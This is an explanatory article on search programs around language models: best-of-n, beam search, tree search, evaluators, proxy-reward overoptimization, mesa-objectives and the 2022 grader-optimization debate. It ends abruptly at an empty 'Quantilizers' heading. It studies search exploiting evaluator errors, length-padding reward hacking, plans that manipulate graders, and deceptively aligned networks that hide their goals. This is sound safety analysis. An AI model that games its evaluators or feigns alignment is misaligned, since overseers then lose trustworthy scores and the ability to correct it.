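# Search programs around language models and the evaluators they optimize against

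## How a search program around a language model works

Search around a language model is a way to get better answers from the model without training it further. An ordinary computer program asks the model for many candidate answers to one problem, scores each one, and returns the candidate with the highest score. This can help because the model's answers vary. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and software draws from those probabilities token by token, so the same question may get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. If the program can tell right answers from wrong ones, drawing more candidates gives it a better chance of returning a right one.

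Researchers consider the method a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation when running a model instead of when training it. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) distinguishes internal scaling, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, from external scaling, in which a program samples candidates and a scoring model guides the choice among them. External scaling, the subject here, interests people who work on AI safety because the program selects hard for whatever scores well, and the score is usually a proxy for something nobody can compute directly.

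### The three parts

Every program of this type has a generator, the language model that proposes candidate answers or steps, and an evaluator, which is whatever scores them. A search wrapper, which is hand-written code, calls both and follows a fixed rule for extending, dropping or returning candidates. The search budget is the number of candidates or steps the wrapper may generate and score for one problem.

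Terminology in the literature is loose. *Advanced Inference Strategies*, a university lecture (Welleck, 2025), lists "reward model", "evaluator", "critic" and "verifier" as rough synonyms. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) calls the outer program a meta-generator and points out that it can treat the language model as a black box. The program only has to send and receive text, so a customer with paid access to a commercial model can build one.

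Developers can replace any part without changing the others. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study, kept the same generator and rule (draw 100 answers, return the top scorer) and changed only the evaluator. The share of correct answers on recent school and competition exams in mathematics and science rose from 63.8% to 72.9%. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) changed the generator instead, using one reward model to score answers from several language models. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared three search rules with the same generator and evaluator.

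An evaluator's code can work with any generator, but its scores may be reliable for only one. Snell and colleagues first tried an evaluator trained on the labels that Lightman and colleagues had published, and found that even the simplest search exploited it easily. They suspect this happened because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions, while their own generator was a PaLM 2 model from Google, whose answers look different.

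### What the evaluator measures

A reward model is a network trained to predict human preference or correctness, and an outcome reward model is one that scores finished answers. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on sampled solutions to mathematics problems, which a program had marked right or wrong by checking the final answer. This method also marks as right any solution that reaches the correct answer through bad reasoning, and the model learns from that label. Where no answer key exists, as with summaries, developers can train on people's preferences between answers.

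A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a network to predict the labels. Multiplying the network's step probabilities gives a score for the whole solution, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. Snell and colleagues also call their network a process reward model, but they had the generator continue many times from a given step and trained the network to predict how often it would reach the correct answer. A faulty step can score well on that measure if the generator usually recovers from it.

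The generator can also score its own candidates. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) asks the model whether a reasoning step is correct and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as a reward. This avoids training a separate network. But the score is the model's own estimate of correctness, so whatever caused a mistake in a step may also lead the model to score that step highly.

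A programmatic verifier is a program that people write rather than train, such as a test suite, a simulator or a proof checker. It measures what they programmed it to measure, for instance whether a piece of code passes particular tests. That is often closer to what they want than a learned score is, although a test suite covers only the cases that somebody thought of. Some systems combine several evaluators. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose score is a weighted sum of a step score, an outcome score and an estimate of future success.

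### Four search rules

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest rule. The wrapper draws n complete answers from the generator, the evaluator scores each one once, and the wrapper returns the answer with the highest score. The idea predates large language models; Welleck and colleagues trace it to 2005 work on parsing sentences.

Step-level beam search uses the evaluator earlier. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tests a version in which the generator writes K candidate next steps, the evaluator scores every unfinished solution, and the wrapper keeps the best b and requests K/b continuations of each. With K = 64 and b = 8, the wrapper deletes 56 partial solutions at every step. It never returns to them, so one low score early on can end a line of reasoning that would have reached the correct answer.

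Tree of thoughts also scores unfinished solutions, but it prompts the language model for the scores. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label partial solutions of an arithmetic puzzle as sure, maybe or impossible. Their wrapper can keep the few best partial solutions after each step, much as beam search does. Alternatively, it can follow the most promising one until the score falls to a threshold, then abandon that branch and back up to try a neighbouring one.

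Monte Carlo tree search explores some parts of a tree of partial solutions more than others. In the version of Hao and colleagues, each round follows a path down the tree, favouring steps with high estimated value or few visits so far. It adds new steps at the end of the path, continues the solution to a finish, and uses the rewards along the way to update the estimate for every step on that path. Poor branches get fewer visits but stay in the tree until the last round, when the wrapper keeps one path and discards the rest. Hao and colleagues often got the best results by keeping the path from the round with the highest reward.

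### A worked example

Lightman and colleagues show a problem roughly like this: a fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? The answer is 14, because 3 × 14 − 7 = 35 and 14/35 = 2/5. The four sampled answers below and their scores are invented for illustration.

| Draw | Reasoning in the answer | Final answer | Proxy score | Correct? |
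|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries 2/5, 4/10, 6/15 and so on until the denominator fits | 14 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 2 | Takes the denominator to be 7 − 3x | 14/11 | 0.22 | No |
| 3 | Solves x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 by way of 5x = 6x − 14 | 14 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 4 | Sets out the same equation neatly, then writes 5x = 6x − 7 | 7 | 0.88 | No |

With three draws, best-of-n returns the correct answer, 14. With a fourth, it returns a wrong answer, 7, because the evaluator gives that solution's neat layout a high score despite a slip in the algebra. The returned answer's score rises from 0.81 to 0.88. When scores rise and accuracy falls like this on average over many problems, the pattern is called overoptimization.

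A different wrapper would have avoided the error with the same candidates and scores. Snell and colleagues use weighted best-of-n, which adds up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer. Here that gives 1.38 for 14 and 0.88 for 7. A different evaluator would also have avoided the error. A few lines of code could substitute 7 into the problem and reject it because the result is 7/14, not 2/5.

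### Proxy reward, true reward and distance from the base distribution

The score in the table is the proxy reward, which the search can compute. Correctness is the true reward, the quality that people want. In practice the wrapper has no access to the true reward, since anyone who could compute it easily would use it as the evaluator. Welleck and colleagues identify two gaps: a reward function approximates a user's judgement of which outputs are acceptable, and the scoring function inside the search approximates the reward function.

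How well the search works depends on how the two rewards are related. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) expresses this relationship as a function that gives the probability that a candidate with a given score is really correct. Where the function rises, a candidate with a higher score is more likely to be correct. If it falls near the top of the scale, the highest-scoring candidates are less likely to be correct than those with slightly lower scores, and a search with a big budget will find those highest-scoring candidates. In his lecture, Welleck similarly splits best-of-n into two approximations. The best score among n samples approximates the highest score any answer could get, and the score itself approximates the truth. Drawing more samples improves only the first approximation.

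Selection also changes how often each answer comes out. Without selection, the generator's answers follow the base distribution. A search program returns high-scoring answers more often than that and low-scoring ones less often. KL divergence measures the size of this shift. It is the average, over the answers the search returns, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under selection and its probability under the base distribution. It is measured in nats and is zero if selection changes nothing. If selection always returns one answer that the generator alone would give once in a hundred draws, the KL divergence is the logarithm of 100, or about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, it grows no faster than roughly the logarithm of n, so each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats.

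Distance from the base distribution matters because of how people measure an evaluator's accuracy. Huang and colleagues define its error as the average squared gap between proxy and true reward over answers drawn from the base distribution. An answer that turns up once in ten thousand draws has little weight in that average. But a search that makes ten thousand draws will probably include it, and will return it if the evaluator overrates it enough. An evaluator can therefore look accurate in testing and still be wrong about the answers a large search selects.

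The generator also limits the search, because no search rule can return an answer that the generator never produces. Coverage is the probability that the base distribution gives to good answers. When coverage is very low, a small number of samples will usually contain no good answer to select, however good the evaluator is.

### Where such search is in use

An August 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues finds tree search at inference time used in mathematical reasoning, code generation with feedback from compilers or tests, planning by software agents, and question answering over retrieved documents. They report that it works best when the finished answer can be checked reliably. In mathematics and programming, papers on Monte Carlo tree search routinely report gains of 10 to 40% over greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step and so produces only one answer. *The Hitchhiker's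 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, among the systems that use tree search.

Search is appealing partly because it can let a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, replace a larger one. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, searching with a process reward model, roughly matches the 32-billion-parameter model of the same family on three mathematics datasets. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) applies the same approach to phones, where a large model does not fit. These are research systems, and papers are weak evidence of what commercial products use.

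Search also produces training data. Developers use it to find good solutions, train the generator or the reward model on them, and repeat the cycle with the improved model. Wei and colleagues list uses in general reasoning, instruction following, medicine and chemistry. Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and Huang and colleagues describe best-of-n and similar methods as widely used throughout this stage for frontier models. At inference time, an evaluator's score affects the choice of one answer and doesn't change the model's weights. The evaluator's mistakes last longer when developers train on the selected answers, because the next generator can learn to repeat errors that the evaluator rewarded.

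### Two questions for the evidence

In a search program, the evaluator supplies the search criterion and is a visible, separate component that somebody chose and can replace. Alignment researchers use the term "mesa-objective" for the criterion that a trained network uses when the network itself runs a search. It is not obvious whether the term also applies to an external evaluator, or whether such an evaluator carries the same dangers.

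Because evaluators make errors, a larger search budget can do harm. One extra draw was enough in the table above, but that table is invented, so it cannot show how often this happens, at what budget, or with which kinds of evaluator. Researchers were still studying these questions in 2026. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) notes that earlier studies of search at inference time had established that more search can help, but not when it stops helping. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) starts from the lack of any principled theory of how beam search scales when the verifier is imperfect.

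## Whether the evaluator counts as a mesa-objective

An evaluator in a search program does much the same job as a mesa-objective, but on the strictest reading of the term it is not one, because people wrote the search that uses it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term to describe a danger inside trained networks. Only some of that danger carries over to an external evaluator, and which parts do depends on the details of the paper's definitions.

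### The 2019 definitions

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because it runs no search. The optimizer was the person who searched through possible designs and chose the cap.

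Training is also an optimizer, since it searches a network's possible weights for those that do well on some criterion, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. If the resulting network also runs a search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is their opposite of "meta") and the criterion of its search the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

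Programmers choose the base objective, but nobody writes the mesa-objective. Training finds it, and training looks only at results:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

In the formula, θ stands for the network's weights and π for a policy, a rule for how to act. The mesa-objective O_mesa determines which policy the network follows, and the base objective O_base scores only that policy, not O_mesa itself. Any mesa-objective that leads to good enough behaviour during training can therefore survive.

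The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger illustrated the inner problem with a network that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. Developers then put it in larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere in the middle. A network that had learned to reach the arrow would skilfully find its way there and miss the exit, even though in the training mazes it would have behaved exactly like a network that had learned to reach the exit. Because two networks can act alike in training and differ afterwards, Hubinger wants a definition based on internal mechanism.

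### The definitions applied to a wrapper

Best-of-n sampling with a reward model is a crude search, but the definition doesn't require a sophisticated one. The search is internal to the whole program but not to the language model, so the whole program is the optimizer.

| Part of the definition | Trained network that searches | Wrapper with a reward model | Wrapper with a programmatic verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
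| Searches among possible outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has an explicit objective | Yes, somewhere in its weights | Yes, a separate network | Yes, a separate program |
| Training finds the objective | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training finds the search rule | Yes | No | No |

When the generator scores its own candidates, the objective again comes from training, but that training had a different purpose. Developers trained the model to write text, then prompted it to judge the candidates. They have less control over its criterion for judging than over a reward model's, because they never fitted it to labels for the task.

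Locating a program's explicit objective isn't enough to establish what it rewards. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, described a maze program with a variable named "my_utility" that stands for the longest path, and a function named "my_maximizer" that minimizes. The program finds the shortest path, and Hubinger agreed that its real objective is the reverse of the labelled one. The name "reward model" could be misleading in the same way, and a reward model's weights are much harder to read than Filan's code. The evaluator may also be only part of the objective. In the worked example above, plain best-of-n returned 7 and weighted best-of-n returned 14 from the same four scores, so the wrapper's rule for combining scores is also part of the objective.

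The strict verdict depends on the last row of the table. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues republished part of the paper as a forum post, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, and one of them wrote in the comments that systems with hard-coded optimization "aren't mesa-optimizers". Alignment researchers also do not normally call a human-written search a "mesa-optimizer", as with the Monte Carlo tree search that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, combines with trained networks.

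One could object that only the objective needs to be learned. If the worry is a criterion that nobody wrote down, it seems to matter little who wrote the loop that applies it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives this objection some support, because one passage uses "mesa-objective" for such a criterion.

### Hard-coded optimization

That passage concerns a design in which people write the search algorithm and the learned part of the system supplies only the objective function. Hubinger and colleagues call this hard-coded optimization, and a wrapper with a reward model fits the description closely. They suggest that the design may let developers "directly specify or train the mesa-objective". So the paper applies the term "mesa-objective" to the objective of a hand-written search, while the later comment denies that such a system is a mesa-optimizer. The two uses are inconsistent, and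 it seems better to ask which dangers the design removes than to argue over the label.

Training an evaluator directly to predict reward removes one source of error. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training environment in which only pressing a button turns on a lamp, always ten seconds later. The base objective rewards light. A network whose objective is button presses and one whose objective is light will both press the button as often as possible, so training that grades only behaviour cannot distinguish them. The data could distinguish them, though, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. A network trained directly to predict reward would have to get the timing right. In general, developers who train an evaluator grade its predictions, and they penalise a wrong prediction even where it would have led to a good action.

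Direct training doesn't help if every training example fits two criteria equally well, because the evaluator may learn either. Hubinger and colleagues concede that a learned model of the base objective remains "underdetermined off-distribution", that is, on inputs unlike the training data. A large search tends to return answers unlike that data.

*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that an explicitly represented objective may be the critical feature of inner optimization, partly because there is little reason to expect systematic misalignment in a system without one, and partly because one account of how capable systems come to deceive depends on it. An external evaluator is a fully explicit objective, and it can repeatedly push a search in the same wrong direction. But Hubinger and colleagues set three further conditions for what they call deceptive alignment, where a network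 behaves well in training only to avoid modification. The network's objective must extend across updates to its weights, it must have some model of the objective that training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. A best-of-n loop that compares answers to one problem and then stops meets none of these conditions, so any deception in such a program has to come from inside one of the networks.

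### Whether hand-written search makes hidden search less likely

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that hard-coded search reduces the benefit of a search inside the network. If the program already looks ahead, a network has less need to learn to do so. Their reasoning starts from a simple model of how training divides its effort. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization (one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities), and the environment has N kinds of situation that each need a separate policy. Building a network that can perform x bits of search when it runs costs f(x) of those bits. Each situation then gets

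(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. With invented figures, let P be 1,000 and let a 20-bit search cost 200 bits to build. With 10 kinds of situation, the network gets 100 bits per situation whether or not it learns to search. With 100 kinds, it gets 10 bits without search and 28 with it. Diverse tasks therefore favour learned search.

The suggestion about hard-coded search does not follow from this model alone. If a wrapper contributes h more bits to every situation, the total rises by h for every value of x, so the best x does not change. The suggestion also requires assuming either that extra search brings smaller and smaller gains once a task is nearly solved, or that running search inside the network carries a penalty. Both assumptions are plausible.

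The suggestion is weaker still for language models, because a hard-coded search can reduce the pressure towards learned search only if it is present while the network trains. Developers usually add a best-of-n wrapper after training the generator, which is too late to affect whether the generator learned to search internally. The suggestion applies better to systems that run the search during training.

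### Whether the objective predicts behaviour

Knowing what a search optimizes does not always make its behaviour predictable. Consider an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses Monte Carlo tree search to find the plan with the highest predicted return. Its objective is expected return, but some researchers argue that knowing this may not help much to predict what the agent will do in unfamiliar surroundings, because the learned model is reliable only in situations like those it has seen. The agent could choose a plan that works in its model but fails in the world. An agent that runs no search may still collect reward in new situations if its learned responses generalize. On this view, the mesa-objective has no special predictive value, and one may as well use what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from the system's actions.

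Defenders of the distinction reply that their view predicts this failure. Someone who knows that the agent evaluates plans with a learned model can expect trouble wherever the model is wrong, while someone who knows only that the agent has so far behaved as if it wanted reward has no particular reason to expect a change. They grant that the behavioural description is often useful and claim only that the internal one gives more warning of how it will break down.

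The reply is persuasive for search programs because their parts can be inspected. Best-of-n scores finished answers without modeling an environment, so anyone with the candidates and their scores can tell exactly which answer the wrapper will return. Predicting the candidates still requires knowledge of the generator. The objection has more force against wrappers that plan actions and use a language model to predict the result of each one. Those wrappers can choose a plan because of a false prediction, even when the evaluator judges the predicted result correctly.

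### Heuristic evaluators and final evaluators

Some people hold that deep enough search makes the evaluator's errors harmless. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi with a tree search and a trained network. The network estimates the value of positions that the search has not yet explored. As the tree grows, more of its lines reach the end of the game, where a real win or loss replaces the estimate and is passed back up the tree. In a fully expanded tree, every line would end in a true outcome, so the network's errors would no longer affect the result and its estimates would only have saved time. Go programs with tree search behave consistently with this account. When ahead, they give up territory to make victory safer, because the search counts only wins, not margins.

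Critics answer that no real search is unlimited. Most lines of play stop at the network's estimate before the game ends, so those estimates largely determine the choice of move. The network may have learned to score positions by something that only correlates with winning, such as capturing pieces. This criticism is compatible with the claim about unlimited search. Successful attacks on strong Go programs suggest that some errors survive at practical search budgets.

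For language models, however, the size of the budget matters less than whether the search has exact rules and real outcomes. The argument about AlphaZero depends on both, and both come from outside the network. The rules determine what position follows each move, and the outcomes show who won. Without them, a deeper search has nothing to correct the estimates with. In the discussion of the post by Hubinger and colleagues, a reader makes the related point that AlphaZero's search generalizes correctly because the program has a perfect simulator of the game.

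A heuristic evaluator guides the search, and something more reliable later confirms or overturns its scores. A final evaluator determines what the program returns, and nothing corrects it. Suppose a chess network rates a position at 0.9 although the opponent can force checkmate in three moves. A search that looks three moves ahead finds the checkmate and drops the estimate to zero. In the worked example above, by contrast, the reward model gave 0.88 to a wrong answer, and drawing another thousand answers would not change that score. The new answers might include one with a higher score, which could be right or wrong. As the budget grows without limit, the game search approaches the best true outcome, while best-of-n approaches the highest proxy reward among all the answers the generator can produce.

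| Program | Evaluator during the search | What settles the result | Effect of an evaluator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game program with tree search | Value network | Rules and final outcome, where the search reaches them | More search can correct it |
| Best-of-n with a reward model | None | Reward model | The program may return a wrong answer |
| Beam search with a process reward model | Process reward model | Often the same model | The program may drop a good line or return a bad answer |
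| Proof search with a proof checker | Learned score for steps | Proof checker | The program may miss a proof |

A language-model wrapper usually has a final evaluator whenever no program can check the finished answer. This is true even when Monte Carlo tree search runs each solution to its end, because the result is a text that still needs a score, unlike a finished game of Go, which is already won or lost. When the rewards come from the language model itself, as in Hao and colleagues' system, a longer search collects more of the model's own estimates. Researchers testing such systems have an answer key, but they use it only to measure accuracy afterwards.

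Proof search comes closest to the game case. A bad step score may lead the program to abandon a promising line, but it cannot make the checker accept a false proof. Test suites lie in between, since they run the code but cover only some cases. So the argument that errors wash out holds for some wrappers, but not for the common kind in which a learned score picks the answer.

### A reward model that favours length

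When a learned score is final, its errors can come from a wrong training target or from bad generalization. Suppose developers want answers that make many relevant points, and they train a reward model to predict people's ratings of answers. Suppose also that every answer in the training data happens to contain one relevant point per hundred words.

| Way of scoring | 300 words, 3 points | 700 words, 2 points |
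|---|---|---|
| What developers want: 2 for each point | 6 | 4 |
| What the people would give: 1.8 for each point, 0.2 per hundred words | 6 | 5 |
| What the reward model learned: 1 for each point, 1 per hundred words | 6 | 9 |

The three rules give identical scores on the training data, so testing on similar answers would not distinguish them. The search then finds a padded 700-word answer that makes only two points. The reward model gives it 9 and the wrapper returns it, although the shorter answer is better by the developers' standard and in the raters' judgement.

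The padded answer's score is 5 too high, and the excess has two parts. The people themselves would have given 5 instead of 4, because length impresses them a little. That part is a wrong training target: a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would still have it. The other 4 is the difference between the reward model's score and the rating it was supposed to predict. That part is bad generalization. In symbols, with r for the reward model's score, p for the people's rating and u for the quality that developers want:

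r − u = (r − p) + (p − u)

Developers can measure r − p by having the same people rate the answers that the search selected, under the same conditions. If the people dislike the padding, their new ratings will also make good training data. If they like it, more of their ratings will only reinforce the preference, and the developers will need to change the instructions, find better-informed raters or check the content directly.

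With respect to the reward model's own training, p − u fits the name "outer alignment failure" well. Calling r − p an inner alignment failure is only an analogy, because the reward model has learned a wrong prediction rule and need not be running any search. Which name applies also depends on how developers use the reward model. When they use it to train a generator, Hubinger and colleagues count it as the base objective, so all of its errors, including the bad generalization, fall under outer alignment. The same network's bias toward length would therefore change category when developers moved the network from a wrapper into a training run. The terms "wrong target" for p − u and "bad generalization" for r − p describe the fault itself, so they apply in both settings.

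### Search inside the generator or the evaluator

A wrapper with an obvious outer search may still contain a mesa-optimizer, because training could have produced one in any of its networks. The generator seems the more likely place, since a model that writes a long chain of reasoning can try an approach, reject it and try another before it submits a candidate. If it selects among approaches by some learned criterion, the wrapper has two objectives, and the evaluator scores only the candidates that pass the inner selection. Drawing more candidates would not help if that criterion shaped all of them in the same way.

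An evaluator could also contain a search, a possibility people have debated for AlphaGo's networks. Some see no incentive for a network to learn search when the program around it already searches, and doubt that a network of that type could do so. Others argue that a value network trained to predict the results of games played with tree search might predict better if it looked ahead itself. This second argument also applies to the process reward model of Snell and colleagues, which predicts the generator's later success from a given step. The model could make that prediction by working out part of the continuation, though it could also rely on surface features of the step.

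On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Hubinger said he had no idea how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, but guessed that most systems at the time were not. He was uncertain because the definition concerns internal mechanism, and researchers could not look inside networks well enough to see whether a search was going on. Reading the wrapper's code does not settle the question either, because the code shows only the search that people wrote. Researchers have to examine the weights and activations, as some have done to look for learned planning in game-playing networks.

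## The argument that maximizing a grader's score means finding its mistakes

In 2022 some alignment researchers argued that no external evaluator, however good, would make a sufficiently capable system safe. They call the evaluator a grader and claim that a system devoted to getting high grades will look for the grader's mistakes. They had in mind AI agents that plan in the real world. How much of the argument applies to a wrapper around a language model depends on how many candidates the wrapper draws and how it draws them.

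### From diamonds to adversarial plans

Suppose developers want an AI system to make as many diamonds as possible. They build an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. They train the actor to propose the plans with the highest grades, and the training succeeds completely. The actor now chooses plans only for their grades, so it plans to make diamonds only where that raises the grade.

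This matters because every grader makes errors. Write the grade of a plan x as

G(x) = V(x) + e(x)

where V(x) is the number of diamonds the plan would really produce and e(x) is the grader's error. The plan with the highest grade may have a large V, a large e or both, and the largest error on offer tends to grow as the actor compares more plans. This is the optimizer's curse: whoever picks the option with the best estimate will, on average, have picked an overestimate. A known remedy is to distrust very high estimates and pull them back towards what one expected beforehand. But those prior expectations can also be wrong, and a wide enough search will find the places where they are.

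The number of possible plans makes the curse much worse. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10 billion ten-step plans and 10²⁰ twenty-step plans. A grader could be right about almost all of them and still fail, since an actor that considers every plan needs to find only one with a huge undeserved grade. The grader therefore has to be robust on every input. Even a panel of simulated people who spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan would not meet this standard, because some long sequence of actions would probably confuse or manipulate them into giving it an enormous grade. Grading plans for a simpler goal, such as petting dogs, doesn't help, because the weakness is in the grader.

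The main proponent of the argument was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even for a grader somewhat smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates, but experiments support the premise that learned graders are fragile. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, offers a best guess that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every non-trivial machine learning system of the time. One of the best defences for image classifiers guaranteed correct answers on 77.8% of test images when changes to the pixels were very small, but on only 54.6% when the changes were three times as large, though still invisible to people.

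The proposed alternative is an agent that wants diamonds themselves. This agent also estimates how good its plans are, and its estimates can be wrong. But it has no reason to look for plans that fool those estimates, since they would leave it with fewer diamonds. Likewise, a person who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is trying to have fun, not to find the most fun-sounding plan. The argument therefore applies to agents that want high grades. It doesn't rule out planning in general, or using grades during training, provided the trained agent doesn't end up wanting the grades.

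### Replies to the argument

One critic replied that planning is too useful to give up, because generating several plans and picking the best is a basic part of capable systems and nobody has a safe substitute. On this view, researchers have to find an objective that is safe to plan against. The critic also thought the argument confused two kinds of grader. An agent can act to manipulate a grader that is a person or machine in the world. A grader that only scores imagined plans inside the agent can still make errors, but the critic found it unclear why those errors should be worse in open-ended settings or lead to dangerous actions.

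The main proponent answered that the argument had always concerned imagined plans. Open-ended settings are harder to grade because more can happen in them. For example, it is easier to describe a real-world situation that plays on a judge's insecurities than to construct a video game position that does. This explains why errors would be more common there, but it doesn't show that the overrated plans would be dangerous. For many wrappers they would not be, as when a reward model overrates a padded essay and the program returns that essay.

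Another critic pointed out that the alternative has a similar problem. Developers who try to make an agent love diamonds might mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and the agent would then work hard to produce pictures. Any method has to select strongly for some kind of plan and can select for the wrong kind. A grader can also be imperfect, as long as the particular actor it grades cannot exploit its errors.

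Defenders replied that values can be somewhat wrong without disaster, because the search is guided by them but doesn't try to maximize them. They added that a design with a grader has to solve two problems, since training can instil the wrong motive and the actor can exploit the grader. The critic still disagreed, because two small problems may matter less than one large one. Neither side had measured the size of these problems, so the question remained open.

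A third objection was that every capable agent has to search, and so will come across dangerous inputs whatever its motives. People consider only a few plans at a time, yet they join cults and adopt disastrous ideologies, sometimes ones they thought up themselves. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. The reply was that people do most of their thinking through habits that suggest a few sensible plans, and that a careful agent would avoid areas where it expects to be misled, while an agent that maximizes over all plans would seek them out.

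Both sides of this exchange accept that limited search carries some risk, but they disagree about how common misleading plans are among those an agent considers and how many plans it has to consider. Researchers can estimate both quantities for a wrapper.

A fourth critic thought the argument really applied to simple, fixed graders facing an enormous space of possibilities. The critic argued that a grader that compares each plan with a billion stored patterns could lose some of them and still work. The critic also argued that an agent with its own idea of diamonds still conflicts with its programmers if their idea differs, even though no conflict is visible inside the agent. After further discussion, the main proponent blamed unclear writing for much of this disagreement and narrowed the definition so that the argument covers only systems in which the grader's output is the main or only thing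 the actor optimizes.

The reward model in a best-of-n program isn't simple, but it usually stays fixed during a search, so retraining it afterwards doesn't protect that search.

### Giving a search a better target

A more hopeful proposal from the same year would use an explicit search to change a network's goal. Suppose training produces a network containing a general-purpose search that takes in a goal and returns a plan. If researchers could find where the network stores the goal, they could replace that goal with a better one. This would remove the inner alignment problem, though they would still have to specify the right goal.

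The argument for expecting such a search is that solving a problem can involve solving subproblems with different goals. A program planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle might first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. A procedure that accepts many goals is therefore useful even to a system with only one final goal. Many of its heuristics would also work for other goals. Straight-line distance, for example, helps find a route between almost any two towns.

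Sceptics doubted that trained networks would contain a search this tidy. They argued that whether a network considers ten plans or a million, the result depends mostly on which plans it generates, and changing the criterion for choosing among them doesn't change how it generates them. Some shortcuts are also specific to one goal. The chess program Stockfish uses rules of thumb and endgame tables to win games, and most of that knowledge would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Others warned that a deceptive network might hide its goal from researchers looking for it.

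Developers can already swap the evaluator in a wrapper, which is the feature sought in this proposal. The objection about where plans come from still applies, because the generator keeps proposing the same kinds of answer, and a new target achieves little if coverage is low by the new standard. Developers also still need an evaluator that gives high scores only to answers that deserve them, which is unattainable, according to the grader argument, when the search is strong enough.

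### How a wrapper differs from the actor

A best-of-n program fits the narrowed definition of grader optimization well, even though it has no motives, because the score alone decides which answer it returns. It also takes a literal maximum, which few real agents do. But that maximum is over the n answers the generator produced, while the actor in the argument chooses among all possible plans.

The generator also doesn't help find the evaluator's mistakes, at least if developers never trained it to score well. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* assesses how likely a main system is to exploit a learned helper by considering the main system's ability and incentive to do so. It subjectively rates the risk as high when developers train the main system on a reward model's scores, and low to medium when they train it only to imitate examples. Best-of-n with an imitative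 generator falls somewhere between the two, because the generator has no incentive to fool the evaluator but the wrapper still selects for outputs that fool it.

In a thought experiment from the 2022 debate, a classifier scores how much an image looks like a face. If someone adjusts pixels freely to raise the score, the result will probably be a strange pattern that scores high but doesn't look like a face to people. Suppose instead that a generative model trained on photographs of faces produces 10,000 images, and the five with the highest scores are selected. One participant bet that all five would look like real faces, because the generator hardly ever produces anything else. Another agreed but noted that choosing one image in 10,000 is only about 13 bits of selection, and that a larger search might apply enough to find a misleading image.

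### A bound for best-of-n

A short calculation makes this precise. Pick any kind of bad answer, and let p be the probability that a single draw from the generator is of that kind. Best-of-n can return such an answer only if at least one of its n draws produced one. For independent draws, the probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

so best-of-n returns this kind of answer with probability at most np. The bound holds for every evaluator, including one that an enemy designed to give bad answers the top score. Here is the worst case for a kind of answer that the generator produces once in 10,000 draws:

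| Draws (n) | Highest possible chance of returning it | Bound np |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | No limit |

Even a terrible evaluator can do little harm through answers this rare if the generator draws only a hundred samples. With 100,000 draws, their rarity no longer gives any protection, and the outcome depends on whether the evaluator overrates them. The grader argument applies to the 100,000-draw end of the table.

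The bound doesn't protect against common faults. If one answer in 20 contains a persuasive error that the evaluator scores above everything else, best-of-100 will return such an answer more than 99% of the time. The bound also limits good answers as well as bad ones. If the generator writes a brilliant proof once in 10,000 attempts, a search with 100 draws has at most a 1% chance of returning it. Developers who raise the number of draws to find rare good answers therefore also give up protection against rare bad ones.

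### Quantilizers

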